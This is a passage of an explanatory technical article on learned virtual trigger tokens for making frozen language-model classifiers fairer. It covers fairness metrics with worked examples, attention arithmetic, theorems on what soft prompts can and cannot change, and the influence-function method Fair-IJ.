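# Virtual trigger tokens for making language models fairer

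## Frozen language models, virtual tokens and measures of group fairness

Virtual trigger tokens are a handful of learned vectors that researchers add to the input of a trained language model to change its output without changing the model's own weights. In work on fairness, the output is usually a decision, such as whether an online comment is toxic, and the aim is for the model to treat groups of people alike by some stated measure. The phrase comes from an IBM study, *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022), which added four, eight or ten "trigger-tokens" to BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by present standards, so that it could recognise toxic comments. The researchers then estimated which training examples had made the classifier less fair and subtracted their effect from its few trainable parameters without retraining it.

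Both parts of the name were already in use. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) describes learned vectors that a network can use as if they were "virtual tokens", and an earlier method, AutoPrompt, that searches for real "trigger words" to attach to every input. *Fairness Reprogramming* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), from the same conference as the IBM study, presents a "fairness trigger". For text, this is also a fixed set of learned vectors, but it is trained for fairness from the start. Other work calls such vectors "soft prompts" or "continuous prompts".

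### How a virtual token works

Software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of *d* numbers, in a large table. In the common small version of BERT, *d* is 768. A comment of *n* tokens thus becomes *n* vectors, which pass through a stack of layers. The central operation in each layer is attention. Every position produces a query, a key and a value, and the match between one position's query and another's key determines how much the other's value contributes to the first position's output. A word's representation therefore comes to depend on the words around it.

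Nothing in this machinery requires the input vectors to come from the table. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, built their method, prompt tuning, on that fact. They put *m* extra vectors of dimension *d* in front of the embedded text, so that the layers receive

$$(p_1, \dots, p_m, e_1, \dots, e_n),$$

where the *e*'s are ordinary embeddings and the *p*'s are free numbers that match no word in the vocabulary. The text then draws on the *p*'s through ordinary attention, as it would on any preceding words.

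Training starts from random values for the *p*'s, or from copies of real word embeddings. The frozen model reads a labelled example with the *p*'s in front and assigns a probability to the correct answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\sum_{t} \log p_{\theta,P}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here *x* is the text, *y* the correct answer token by token, θ the frozen weights and *P* the block of virtual tokens. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each number contributed to the loss, still carries the error signal back through every frozen layer to the input. The optimiser then changes only the *m* × *d* numbers in *P*. Training on many examples produces one block of vectors that is used for every input. A comment about Muslims and a comment about gardening get the same virtual tokens, so any difference in the tokens' effect must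 arise inside the frozen layers, where the tokens mix with the text.

Virtual tokens add few trainable numbers. On an 11-billion-weight version of T5, a Google model, five virtual tokens add 20,480. On BERT, which has about 110 million weights, sixteen add 12,288, or roughly one for every nine thousand weights. Ten trigger tokens of the same width would add 7,680. The small count matters for the IBM method because the computation needed to estimate each training example's effect grows rapidly with the number of trainable numbers.

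Tuning only a few input vectors works less well on small models. Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning matched the tuning of all weights on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, only when T5 reached 11 billion weights. BERT has about a hundredth as many, so the original trigger-token experiments used a model in the size range where input vectors are likely to be least effective.

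The method has hardly changed since. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, train 32 virtual tokens on frozen Qwen and Llama models of up to 9 billion weights, so that the models rate chatbot replies for bias and toxicity more like human annotators do. They use a separate block of tokens for each quality the models rate, and swap blocks without changing the model.

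### What virtual tokens are not

A written prompt also steers a frozen model by adding something before the text, but it can only use existing words, each with a fixed embedding. Virtual tokens can take any value in the *d*-dimensional space, so gradient descent can find them, but they are hard to read. When Lester and colleagues looked up the real words nearest to their trained vectors, they mostly found the words they had used as starting values and little else they could interpret.

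Prefix tuning, the method of Li and Liang, adds learned vectors to the attention keys and values in every layer, which gives it more influence over the computation than prompt tuning. Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, used both methods on BERT with sixteen positions each. Prefix tuning needed 294,912 trainable numbers and prompt tuning needed 12,288. The difference is a factor of 24 because prefix tuning trains separate vectors for the keys and values in each of BERT's twelve layers.

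LoRA (low-rank adaptation) changes a model's effective weights. According to *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Models* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2024), training keeps a weight matrix fixed and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it, and engineers can later merge that product into the matrix so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original. Virtual tokens leave the weights unchanged, so deleting them restores the original model exactly, but they occupy *m* positions of every input while in use.

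### Three measures on one example

Whether a set of tokens has made a classifier fairer depends on how fairness is measured. Most of the literature uses group fairness. In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) define this as approximate equality between social groups on a chosen statistic. They stress that the choice of statistic is subjective and depends on context. They also call group fairness somewhat weak, since a model can be fair to women and to Muslims by such a measure and still be unfair to Muslim women.

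Suppose a toxicity classifier screens 100 comments that mention a certain religion (group A) and 100 that do not (group B). Sattigeri and colleagues form their groups in a similar way, so a comment's group depends on what it is about, not who wrote it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 20 | 10 |
| Toxic comments flagged | 14 | 7 |
| Harmless comments | 80 | 90 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 16 | 9 |
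| Share of all comments flagged | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| True positive rate (toxic comments flagged) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate (harmless comments flagged) | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The **demographic parity gap** is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions (here, flags), correct or not. Group A has 30 flags in 100 comments and group B has 16 in 100, so the gap is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14.

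The **equalised odds gap** takes the true label into account. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced the criterion: among comments with the same true label, the prediction must be independent of the group. For a yes-or-no classifier this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Sattigeri and colleagues add the two differences together:

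$$\Delta_{EO} = \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0, Y=y) \right|,$$

where *Ŷ* is the prediction, *Y* the true label and *S* the group. In the example the classifier catches 70% of toxic comments in both groups, which contributes nothing. It wrongly flags 20% of harmless comments in group A and 10% in group B, which contributes 0.10. The gap is therefore 0.10, and all of it falls on harmless comments that mention the religion.

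A classifier can satisfy one criterion and fail the other. One that made no mistakes would flag 20 comments in group A and 10 in group B, so its equalised odds gap would be zero but its demographic parity gap would be 0.10. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the user guide of an open-source fairness library, calls equalised odds the stricter of the two. That cannot be right when the groups differ in how much toxic text they contain, because a perfect classifier then satisfies equalised odds but not demographic parity. The guide gives more useful advice on choosing between them. Demographic parity makes sense if one distrusts the labels or thinks the pattern they record is itself unjust, while equalised odds assumes that the labels measure the right thing. If annotators were too quick to mark comments about a religion as toxic, a classifier could copy their error and show no equalised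 odds gap.

**Balanced accuracy** is the mean of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases. Across both groups, the classifier catches 21 of 30 toxic comments (70%) and correctly passes 145 of 170 harmless ones (85.3%), so its balanced accuracy is about 78%. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because the classifier is right on 166 of 200 comments (83%), while a constant predictor that never flags anything is right on 170 (85%). The constant predictor also has no gap of either kind, because it treats every comment the same way. Its failure shows only in its balanced accuracy, which is 50%, the same as chance.

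A small gap is therefore weak evidence of improvement on its own. If we discard half of the flags from the classifier above at random, the demographic parity gap falls on average from 0.14 to 0.07 and the equalised odds gap from 0.10 to 0.05, without removing bias in any useful sense. Balanced accuracy drops from 78% to about 64%. A method that halves a gap deserves credit to the extent that it loses less balanced accuracy than this.

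### Why gaps from different papers do not compare

The definitions above don't specify how to combine several differences into one number, and researchers do it in different ways. Sattigeri and colleagues add the two rate differences. Fairlearn's function for this measure returns the larger of the two by default, or their mean on request. Zhang and colleagues compare each group's rate with the overall rate, add up the distances and halve the result. The table applies all four formulas to the example and to a variant in which the classifier detects only 6 of the 10 toxic comments in group B, so that the true positive rates also differ by 0.10.

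| Formula for the equalised odds gap | Example | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of differences (Sattigeri and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Larger difference (Fairlearn, default) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean difference (Fairlearn, option) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Halved distances to the overall rate (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.05 | 0.10 |

One classifier therefore scores 0.10 or 0.05 depending on the formula, and the variant is twice as unfair as the original by three of the formulas and no worse by the fourth. Zhang and colleagues also report their scores with a minus sign, so that higher is better. The demographic parity gap is more consistent, since both 2022 studies' formulas give 0.14 here, where there are two groups. But some researchers report a ratio instead of a difference, and 0.16 divided by 0.30 is 0.53, which looks like a different finding.

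Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, surveyed these habits and counted nine ways of combining groups and three of combining classes. They conclude that such choices have kept methods from being directly comparable, and they ask researchers to state the statistic, the unit (score, gap or ratio) and how they combine groups and classes. Results on trigger tokens are safest to compare between rows of the same study, where the formula and the data stay fixed.

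### Unequal decisions and stereotyped text

All of these measures concern decisions. A second family of tests asks whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences. CrowS-Pairs, for instance, consists of pairs of sentences of which one is more stereotyping, and StereoSet offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated way to complete a sentence. The usual result is a stereotype score, which Xie and Lukasiewicz define as the percentage of examples in which the model favours the stereotyped version over its opposite. The ideal is 50%. (In balanced accuracy the same figure means that a classifier has learned nothing.)

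Gallegos and colleagues divide the underlying harms into allocational and representational harms. Allocational harms are direct or indirect discrimination in what people receive. A moderation filter that hides harmless comments about one religion twice as often as those about others causes this kind of harm. Representational harms include stereotyping, misrepresentation and derogatory language. A model that assigns a higher probability to "he is a doctor" than to "she is a doctor" reflects a stereotype, though it may never be used to make decisions about doctors.

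Sources disagree on how closely representational and allocational bias go together. A review from May 2026, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, describes allocational bias as a direct consequence of representational bias. That may be true of society at large, but it looks too optimistic as a guide to measurement. Han and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and others that found no reliable correlation between bias in the geometry of a model's representations and gaps in its performance on tasks. This evidence is indirect, because the geometric tests differ from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that act on a user's behalf, argues that current systems can treat groups equally in words but unequally in actions, because the step from language to an executable decision is non-linear and depends on context.

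The two kinds of test can also show bias against different groups. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) studied gender bias in six models built to return decisions. Five of them gave men a lower probability of the favourable answer, while the stereotype-consistent answers in another of the study's tests concerned women, men and trans people. A good stereotype score would not have revealed the lower probabilities for men. Studies of virtual tokens also differ in which kind of test they use. Sattigeri and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues measured gaps in decisions, while Xie and Lukasiewicz measured mainly the preference for stereotyped text.

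## Theory: what learned vectors at the input can change in a frozen model

Virtual tokens can affect a decision only through attention, because no other operation in a frozen model lets one position influence another. The arithmetic of a single attention head therefore shows most of what they can do directly.

### One virtual token in one attention head

Take one position in the text, with query *q*. The head turns the matches between *q* and the text tokens' keys *k* into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values *v* with those weights:

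$$a_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_j}}{\sum_r e^{q\cdot k_r}}, \qquad o = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

(Real models also divide each match by a constant, which makes no difference here.) A virtual token brings its own key and value, *k*<sub>p</sub> and *v*<sub>p</sub>. Its weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_p}}{e^{q\cdot k_p} + \sum_r e^{q\cdot k_r}}.$$

If the text's keys and values stay fixed, the only change to the text tokens' weights is one extra term in the denominator. Every text weight shrinks by the same factor, from *a<sub>j</sub>* to (1 − α)*a<sub>j</sub>*, and the new output is

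$$o_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\, v_p.$$

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derived this form for prefix tuning. With several virtual tokens, α is their combined weight and *v*<sub>p</sub> is the attention-weighted average of their values.

Suppose two text tokens have exponentiated matches of 1 and 3, giving them attention weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and their values are 0 and 1. The head returns 0.75. Adding a virtual token with an exponentiated match of 4 and a value of 0 takes half of the attention, so the text tokens' weights drop to 0.125 and 0.375 and the output falls to 0.375. The ratio between the text tokens' weights is still 1:3, and no virtual token could change it in this layer.

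The same virtual token can affect another comment differently, because α depends on the query. If the query in a second comment matches the virtual token poorly, with an exponentiated match of 0.2 instead of 4, then α is about 0.05 and the output falls only from 0.75 to 0.71. The effect also depends on the length of the text, because all virtual and text tokens share one denominator in the formula that *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) gives. If every match were equal, ten virtual tokens would receive half of the attention in a comment of ten tokens and 5% in a comment of 190.

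One special case is relevant to the original trigger tokens. A BERT classifier usually bases its decision on a special token that is identical in every comment. In the first layer, that token always has the same query, so the virtual tokens contribute a vector to it that differs between comments only in size.

Virtual tokens also have no setting that switches them off. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that no prefix is neutral on a head whose value and output matrices have a non-zero product. Inserting untrained vectors can therefore change a classifier's decisions, so a fairness experiment should separate that effect from the effect of training.

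### What changes in later layers

The derivation assumes that the text's keys and values stay fixed. This holds in the first layer, as long as adding the tokens does not change how the model encodes the text's positions. After that layer, the text's representations have changed, and the next layer computes its keys, queries and values from the changed representations.

For example, suppose a query in the second layer is 1 and the keys for the same two words are 0 and 1.1. The exponentiated matches are 1 and 3, as before. If the virtual token pulled the second word's representation halfway to zero in the first layer, that word's key is now 0.55 and its exponentiated match is 1.73. The ratio has changed from 1:3 to 1:1.73, although the virtual token could not change the ratio in the first layer.

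Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out how far this indirect effect goes for two attention layers with nothing between them. Write *t<sub>i</sub>* for the original first-layer output at position *i*, α<sub>i</sub> for the virtual token's weight there, μ for its value vector, and *H* for the frozen matrix that compares queries with keys. The second-layer match between positions *i* and *j* becomes, up to a constant factor,

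$$\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu^{\top}H\mu + (1-\alpha_i)\alpha_j\, t_i^{\top}H\mu + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^{\top}Ht_j + (1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_i^{\top}Ht_j.$$

The last term is the original match, scaled down. The two middle terms let the virtual token make a given word more or less prominent as a query or as a key. But *H*, which full fine-tuning can change, stays the same here, so the model still compares the content of one word with the content of another the way it learned to in pretraining.

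The paper's abstract goes further and says that the relative attention over the content cannot change, which is too strong a claim for a deep model. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* specifies that each layer keeps the attention ratios it would have without its own prefix. These ratios match the original model's only in the lowest layer that has a prefix.

In a decoder, which writes text from left to right, virtual tokens at the front cannot attend to the words after them. Their keys and values in every layer are therefore the same for every input, and prompt tuning is a restricted form of prefix tuning. BERT is an encoder and attends in both directions. From the second layer on, its virtual tokens contain information from the comment, so *v*<sub>p</sub> varies with the input. The *Atlas* leaves open how prompt tuning relates to prefix tuning in encoders, so limits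 proved for deep prefixes don't automatically carry over to the IBM trigger tokens.

### Proofs that a prompt can produce any function

Several theorems seem to imply that virtual tokens can do anything. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves one for Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input. For any permitted error and any given multiple, a single transformer (the type of network that BERT and its successors use) can approximate every such function to within that error, given the right prompt for each.

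The proof constructs the network. It first rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite but enormous number of possible functions, and assigns each function its own prompt. It then sets the network's weights so that each prompt makes the network compute the corresponding function, which means the prompt selects a function already built into the weights.

Petrov and colleagues give a smaller example of the same idea. For a vocabulary of *V* words, they build a transformer in which one virtual token can specify any mapping from an input word to an output word. The token has *V* coordinates, and coordinate *i* stores the output for word *i*, so the network only has to look up the right coordinate.

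Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, later simplified the network by reducing its attention part to one layer with one head. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) proved a similar result for prefix tuning. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shortened the prompt by changing the network's activation function. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed the need for specially chosen weights.

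| Proof | Frozen model | Functions it covers | Cost or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Deep network with weights built for the proof | Lipschitz functions from sequences to sequences | Number of layers grows exponentially with input and prompt size |
| Hu and colleagues | One attention layer and two feed-forward layers, with built weights | The same | Prompt length and layer width grow exponentially |
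| *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* | One attention head; for sequences, depth proportional to their length | Continuous functions; functions from sequences to sequences | Prefix length depends on the precision required |
| *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* | Eight layers, with a special activation function in the first | Continuous functions | Ordinary models do not use this activation function |
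| Hsu and Lai | One attention layer with random weights | Hölder functions (a looser smoothness condition) of a single input vector | One virtual token per sample point, with growing norms |

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem of Hu and colleagues to vectors of BERT's size and the easy task of memorising two input–output pairs of two tokens each. With the paper's values, the formula for prompt length gives about 10<sup>641</sup> virtual tokens, while the universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. (The paper prints a far larger number, 10 to the power 10<sup>640</sup>, which the formula does not yield.) Hu and colleagues call their formula a lower bound, but the theorem shows only that their construction works at this length and does not rule out shorter prompts.

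The formula for one head explains Hsu and Lai's theorem. Each virtual token represents one sample point of the target function. Its key matches queries near that point, and its value carries the function's output there. The construction also raises the virtual tokens' matches until α is close to 1, so the head practically ignores the input's own value and returns an average of the stored outputs, weighted by how close their sample points are to the query. This average is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a classical statistical method, computed here by an untrained network. The construction needs many tokens. For a Lipschitz function of ten underlying dimensions, the error bound shrinks roughly as *n*<sup>−1/6</sup> with *n* tokens, so halving it takes about 64 times as many.

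### Proofs that some tasks are out of reach

Wang and colleagues also proved that a prompt can't always make a frozen one-layer model fit even two examples. Their two inputs end in the same token but require different outputs at that position. Because the final token has the same query in both cases, the virtual tokens add a vector in the same direction. The researchers chose the examples so that no single direction can correct both outputs, however many virtual tokens are added.

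The theorem assumes full-rank attention matrices, outputs that the layer could in principle produce, and a condition on dimensions that holds, for instance, when the feed-forward part is weak enough to be invertible. In a test with ten-dimensional tokens, lengthening the prompt beyond a certain point stopped reducing the error, while LoRA on the feed-forward part fitted the examples almost perfectly. Meyer and colleagues later removed most of the assumptions and extended the result to several heads and to approximate answers, but their result still assumes a single layer.

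Wang and colleagues' counterexample is consistent with Hsu and Lai's result, although both use single-layer models. The counterexample depends on two inputs sharing a query. In Hsu and Lai's model, each input is one vector, so different inputs always have different queries.

In another theorem, Wang and colleagues construct datasets of *n* examples, with *n* smaller than the embedding dimension, that a one-layer model cannot memorise exactly with a prompt of fewer than *n* tokens. Ten trigger tokens could therefore fail to memorise eleven such examples. This is a worst case, and a classifier that only has to get most comments right does not need to memorise any of them.

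For deeper models, Wang and colleagues show that a transformer is invertible if neither the attention part nor the feed-forward part of any layer can stretch differences between its inputs. Two different inputs then always produce different outputs, whatever prompt of the permitted size is added. No such prompt could therefore give two comments that differ only in the religion they mention exactly the same output vectors. The model could still make the same decision about both, since both outputs can fall on the same side of the threshold. The condition is also easy to violate, because the researchers' bound on stretching grows with the square of the input's norm, prompt included. When they trained a prompt on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, the prompt's norm kept rising until the loss levelled off.

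Meyer and colleagues' main result applies to a transformer of any depth. They fix the size of the vectors, the required precision and how much the network can stretch the distance between inputs. Prompts that lie very close together produce nearly the same outputs, so a prompt of a given length can produce only a limited number of distinguishable sets of answers. As examples are added, the number of possible sets of answers outgrows this limit, so the number of arbitrary input–output pairs a prompt can reliably impose grows at most in proportion to its length. A second theorem gives a limit that holds for prompts of any length.

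*Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization* proves that a transformer of constant size can memorise *n* pairs with a prompt whose length grows only with the square root of *n*, apart from logarithmic factors. This seems to contradict the first of these results, but both can be true if each virtual token carries more information as *n* grows. Meyer and colleagues' theorem assumes fixed precision and fixed stretching, which do not allow this.

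### Why the two sets of theorems are compatible

Most of the universality theorems have the form "there is a model such that, for every function, there is a prompt". Someone who wants to adapt BERT already has a model, with weights that came from pretraining on text. That training didn't give BERT a numbered list of functions or teach it to read lookup tables. Hsu and Lai's theorem starts from weights that nobody chose, but its prompt must hold the entire function, and its input has no relations between words. Neither setup resembles adapting BERT by putting four to ten vectors in front of a comment.

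Petrov and colleagues tested prefix tuning on very small models trained on ordinary examples. They trained a one-layer transformer to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix tuning with one vector scored 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and a prefix in its only layer could not reverse that.

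They then trained a one-layer model with four heads on four tasks at once: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each number and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated the task, so the model guessed and got each one right about a quarter of the time. A learned prefix raised accuracy on a chosen task to 90–98%. The heads had already learned the attention patterns they needed, and the constant shift from the prefix selected among them.

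Making the model deeper helped only with combinations of old skills. With a prefix, a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks reached 93% accuracy on a new task, sorting upwards and then adding one, but only 1% on another, replacing each number by how often it occurs. A shortage of trainable parameters does not explain the failure, because in a four-layer model LoRA learned this counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with exactly as many trainable parameters scored 0%. The researchers acknowledge that it remains open how far these toy results apply to large models, which learn many more skills that can be combined.

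Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) find a similar limit with a different argument in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. In their account, an ideal pretrained model has seen many tasks and uses the input to infer which one it is facing. A prompt provides evidence for that inference. It can make the model optimal for a single task that pretraining covered, but it may fail for a mixture of tasks or for a substantially new one.

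They checked this with small networks that had learned to predict flips of coins with random biases. Six learned vectors were enough to make a network predict optimally for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. No prompt made it optimal for a coin whose bias is either 20% or 80%, because evidence strong enough to rule out all other biases tends to rule out one of these two as well. Changing the weights solved the problem. Soft prompts also improved the predictions of untrained networks, which the statistical account does not explain, so the limits of what soft prompts can change are less clear than the theory alone suggests.

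### What follows for fairness

Suppose the head in the numerical example feeds directly into a toxicity decision, and the classifier flags every comment with an output above 0.5. The virtual token lowers the first comment from 0.75 to 0.375, which removes its flag, and leaves the second flagged at 0.71. If the token's key matches comments that mention a religion, the token acts as a correction for that group without requiring a group label when the classifier is in use. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the comments that lose their flags were harmless, and the same mechanism could just as easily create a disparity between groups.

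If α is the same for all comments, the token shrinks all differences between outputs by the same proportion. For example, when α is 0.5 and the token's value is 0, average outputs of 0.6 for one group and 0.4 for the other become 0.3 and 0.2. The difference between the groups halves, but so does the difference between toxic and harmless comments. As α approaches 1, the head's outputs for all comments approach the same value, like those of a constant predictor.

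If a frozen model already represents insults separately from mentions of a religion, the tokens can amplify the first signal, suppress the second or shift the point at which the model flags a comment. If the model didn't learn to distinguish hostile from neutral uses of a religious term during pretraining, the sorting and counting experiments suggest that the distinction will be hard to add with a few input vectors, and that a small change to the weights may work better. Suppression also leaves the underlying computation in place. Petrov and colleagues infer from the success of adversarial prompts that safety training masks undesirable skills without removing them. A biased association that a virtual token suppresses could likewise return with a different input.

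None of these theorems guarantees that training finds a fair setting. The positive ones prove that a suitable prompt exists, but not that gradient descent will find it with a few thousand labelled comments. Even a perfect optimiser would only minimise the loss, and the ordinary loss rewards matching the labels, including any biased ones. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' theorem that a trigger can mask group membership, the results above do not involve groups.

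## Theory: tracing unfairness to training examples through a few parameters

Fair-IJ, Sattigeri and colleagues' method, runs after ordinary training. It estimates how each training comment affects the gap between groups, selects the comments that widen the gap most, and changes the model's parameters to roughly the values they would have had without those comments. "IJ" stands for infinitesimal jackknife. The jackknife is a statistical technique that recomputes an estimate with each data point left out in turn, and the infinitesimal version replaces the recomputing with a derivative.

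Machine learning researchers usually call the same derivative an influence function. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to robust statistics in the 1970s and its use in deep learning to a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang.

### How the trained numbers depend on one comment

From here on, θ stands for the numbers that training changes: the virtual tokens and the classifier head, a small layer that turns BERT's output into a decision. (In the loss formula for prompt tuning, θ stood for the frozen weights.) Let ℓ<sub>n</sub> be the loss on comment *n* and *g<sub>n</sub>* its gradient at the trained values. Now give each of the *N* comments a weight *w<sub>n</sub>* in the training loss:

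$$\theta(w) = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\, \ell_n(\theta).$$

When every weight is 1, this is ordinary training. Setting *w<sub>n</sub>* to 0 is the same as training without comment *n*. The IBM team had 269,038 training comments, so retraining once for each was impractical, but the derivative with respect to a weight can be computed without retraining.

At the minimum, the weighted gradients add up to zero. Raising *w<sub>n</sub>* a little disturbs this balance by *g<sub>n</sub>*/*N* per unit of weight, and θ has to move until the sum is zero again. The Hessian *H* of the average loss describes how the average gradient changes as θ moves, so

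$$\frac{g_n}{N} + H\,\frac{d\theta}{dw_n} = 0, \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dw_n} = -\frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1} g_n.$$

Giving a comment more weight moves θ in a direction that lowers the loss on that comment. The inverse Hessian makes the move larger in directions where the average loss curves less.

Grosse and colleagues include the factor 1/*N*, but Sattigeri and colleagues leave it out and write −*H*<sup>−1</sup>*g<sub>n</sub>*. Leaving it out makes every step *N* times too long, but it doesn't change which comments rank highest, and a scale that the researchers tune at the end can correct the length. The formulas below also leave out the factor.

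The derivation needs a loss that is twice differentiable, an invertible Hessian and a θ at which the average gradient is zero. Researchers rarely train neural networks that far. Sattigeri and colleagues rely on earlier work in which the approximation got worse only gradually as θ moved away from such a point.

### The influence of a comment on a fairness gap

The demographic parity gap depends on counts of flagged comments. A tiny change in θ usually leaves a count unchanged, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives no guidance. Sattigeri and colleagues therefore replace the share of flagged comments with the average predicted probability *h<sub>θ</sub>*(*x*):

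$$M(\theta) = \left|\, \operatorname{mean}_{S=1} h_\theta(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{S=0} h_\theta(x) \,\right|.$$

The substitute can differ a lot from the gap itself. If a classifier gave every comment in one group a probability of 0.51 and every comment in the other 0.49, *M* would be 0.02, but with a threshold of 0.5 the gap in flags would be 1. For equalised odds, *M* is the same kind of difference, computed separately for toxic and harmless comments and then added. (One of the printed formulas puts the absolute value around the whole sum, which would let opposite differences cancel out. The definition earlier in the paper does not.)

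The chain rule then gives the influence score of comment *n*:

$$I_n = -\nabla M^{\top} H^{-1} g_n.$$

A positive score means that more weight on the comment would widen the gap, so less weight should narrow it. The researchers compute *M* on a separate validation set, which worked better for them than using the training data. Group labels enter the formula only through *M*, so the calculation doesn't need them for the training comments. The finished classifier doesn't need them for the comments it screens either.

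A high score doesn't prove that a comment is biased or badly labelled. At the minimum the gradients sum to zero, so the scores do too. Unless every score is exactly zero, some comments must have positive ones, however careful the annotators were. A correctly labelled abusive comment about Muslims, for example, can get a positive score because it teaches the classifier to flag more comments in that group. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions for language-model pretraining, similarly warns that a training example can score highly because it shares a different feature with the behaviour under study, one that merely occurs together with the feature the researcher cares about.

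### The edit, and a case with one parameter

Fair-IJ gives a weight of 0 to comments with positive influence and leaves the rest at 1. Each dropped comment's weight changes by −1, which reverses the sign of its derivative. If *D*<sub>−</sub> is the set of dropped comments, the edited parameters are

$$\theta_{\text{fair}} = \theta + \sum_{m \in D_-} H^{-1} g_m.$$

Suppose the classifier has one trainable number, with *H* = 2 and ∇*M* = 0.4, and consider three of its training examples.

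| Example | Gradient *g* | *H*<sup>−1</sup>*g* | Influence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | Keep |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.1 | Drop |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −0.4 | Keep |

Only the second example widens the gap. Dropping it moves θ by −0.25, which changes *M* by about 0.4 × (−0.25) = −0.1. These three gradients add up to 2.5, so the rest of the training set must contribute −2.5 to bring the total to zero. If the set had 1,000 examples, the formula with the factor 1/*N* would give a change of only −0.00025 in θ and −0.0001 in *M*. A single example among a thousand seldom has much effect, and the formula without 1/*N* overstates that effect a thousandfold.

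### What Proposition 3.1 guarantees

The paper's Proposition 3.1 justifies the selection rule. It replaces the gap with its linear approximation in the weights:

$$\overline{M}(w) = M(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_{n} I_n\,(w_n - 1).$$

Each comment has its own term in this sum. Keeping the comment contributes 0 and dropping it contributes −*I<sub>n</sub>*, which lowers the total only if *I<sub>n</sub>* is positive. Dropping exactly the comments with positive influence therefore gives the lowest total possible for any choice of zeros and ones. This proof applies only to the linear approximation, so the real gap may not shrink.

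The real gap is an absolute value, so it cannot go below zero. If *M* starts at 0.05 in the one-parameter case, the approximation predicts −0.05 after the edit. In reality, the other group would then have the higher average probability, again by about 0.05. The method can overshoot further as it drops more comments with positive scores.

Dropping comments also changes the Hessian, which the formula holds fixed. If all losses are quadratic and every comment contributes equally to the curvature, removing a share *s* of the data moves θ by 1/(1 − *s*) times the predicted step. The error is under 1% for 2,000 of the 269,038 comments, but for half of them the true step is twice the prediction. The error can be much larger in directions where the dropped comments supply most of the curvature. Adding up the scores of individual comments also ignores interactions between them, as Sun, Liu and colleagues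 (2025) point out in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*. For example, removing one of two near-identical comments may change little because the other remains, but removing both may change a lot.

The approximation is harder to trust for virtual tokens than for a linear head. With BERT frozen, the usual loss of a linear head on BERT's output is convex, so its curvature is never negative. The tokens act through twelve layers of attention, and their loss can curve downwards in some directions. If *H* were −2 instead of 2 in the one-parameter case, every score would change sign, and the method would drop the first and third examples and keep the second.

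Sattigeri and colleagues also considered a stricter rule that drops only comments that increase both the gap and the validation loss. This rule has the same kind of guarantee for both quantities, but they saw no consistent benefit in early experiments and did not pursue it.

### Approximating the inverse Hessian

Both the scores and the edit require the product of *H*<sup>−1</sup> with some vector *v*. Fair-IJ approximates it with a method based on WoodFisher, which other researchers had developed for compressing neural networks. WoodFisher replaces the Hessian with an average of products of gradients:

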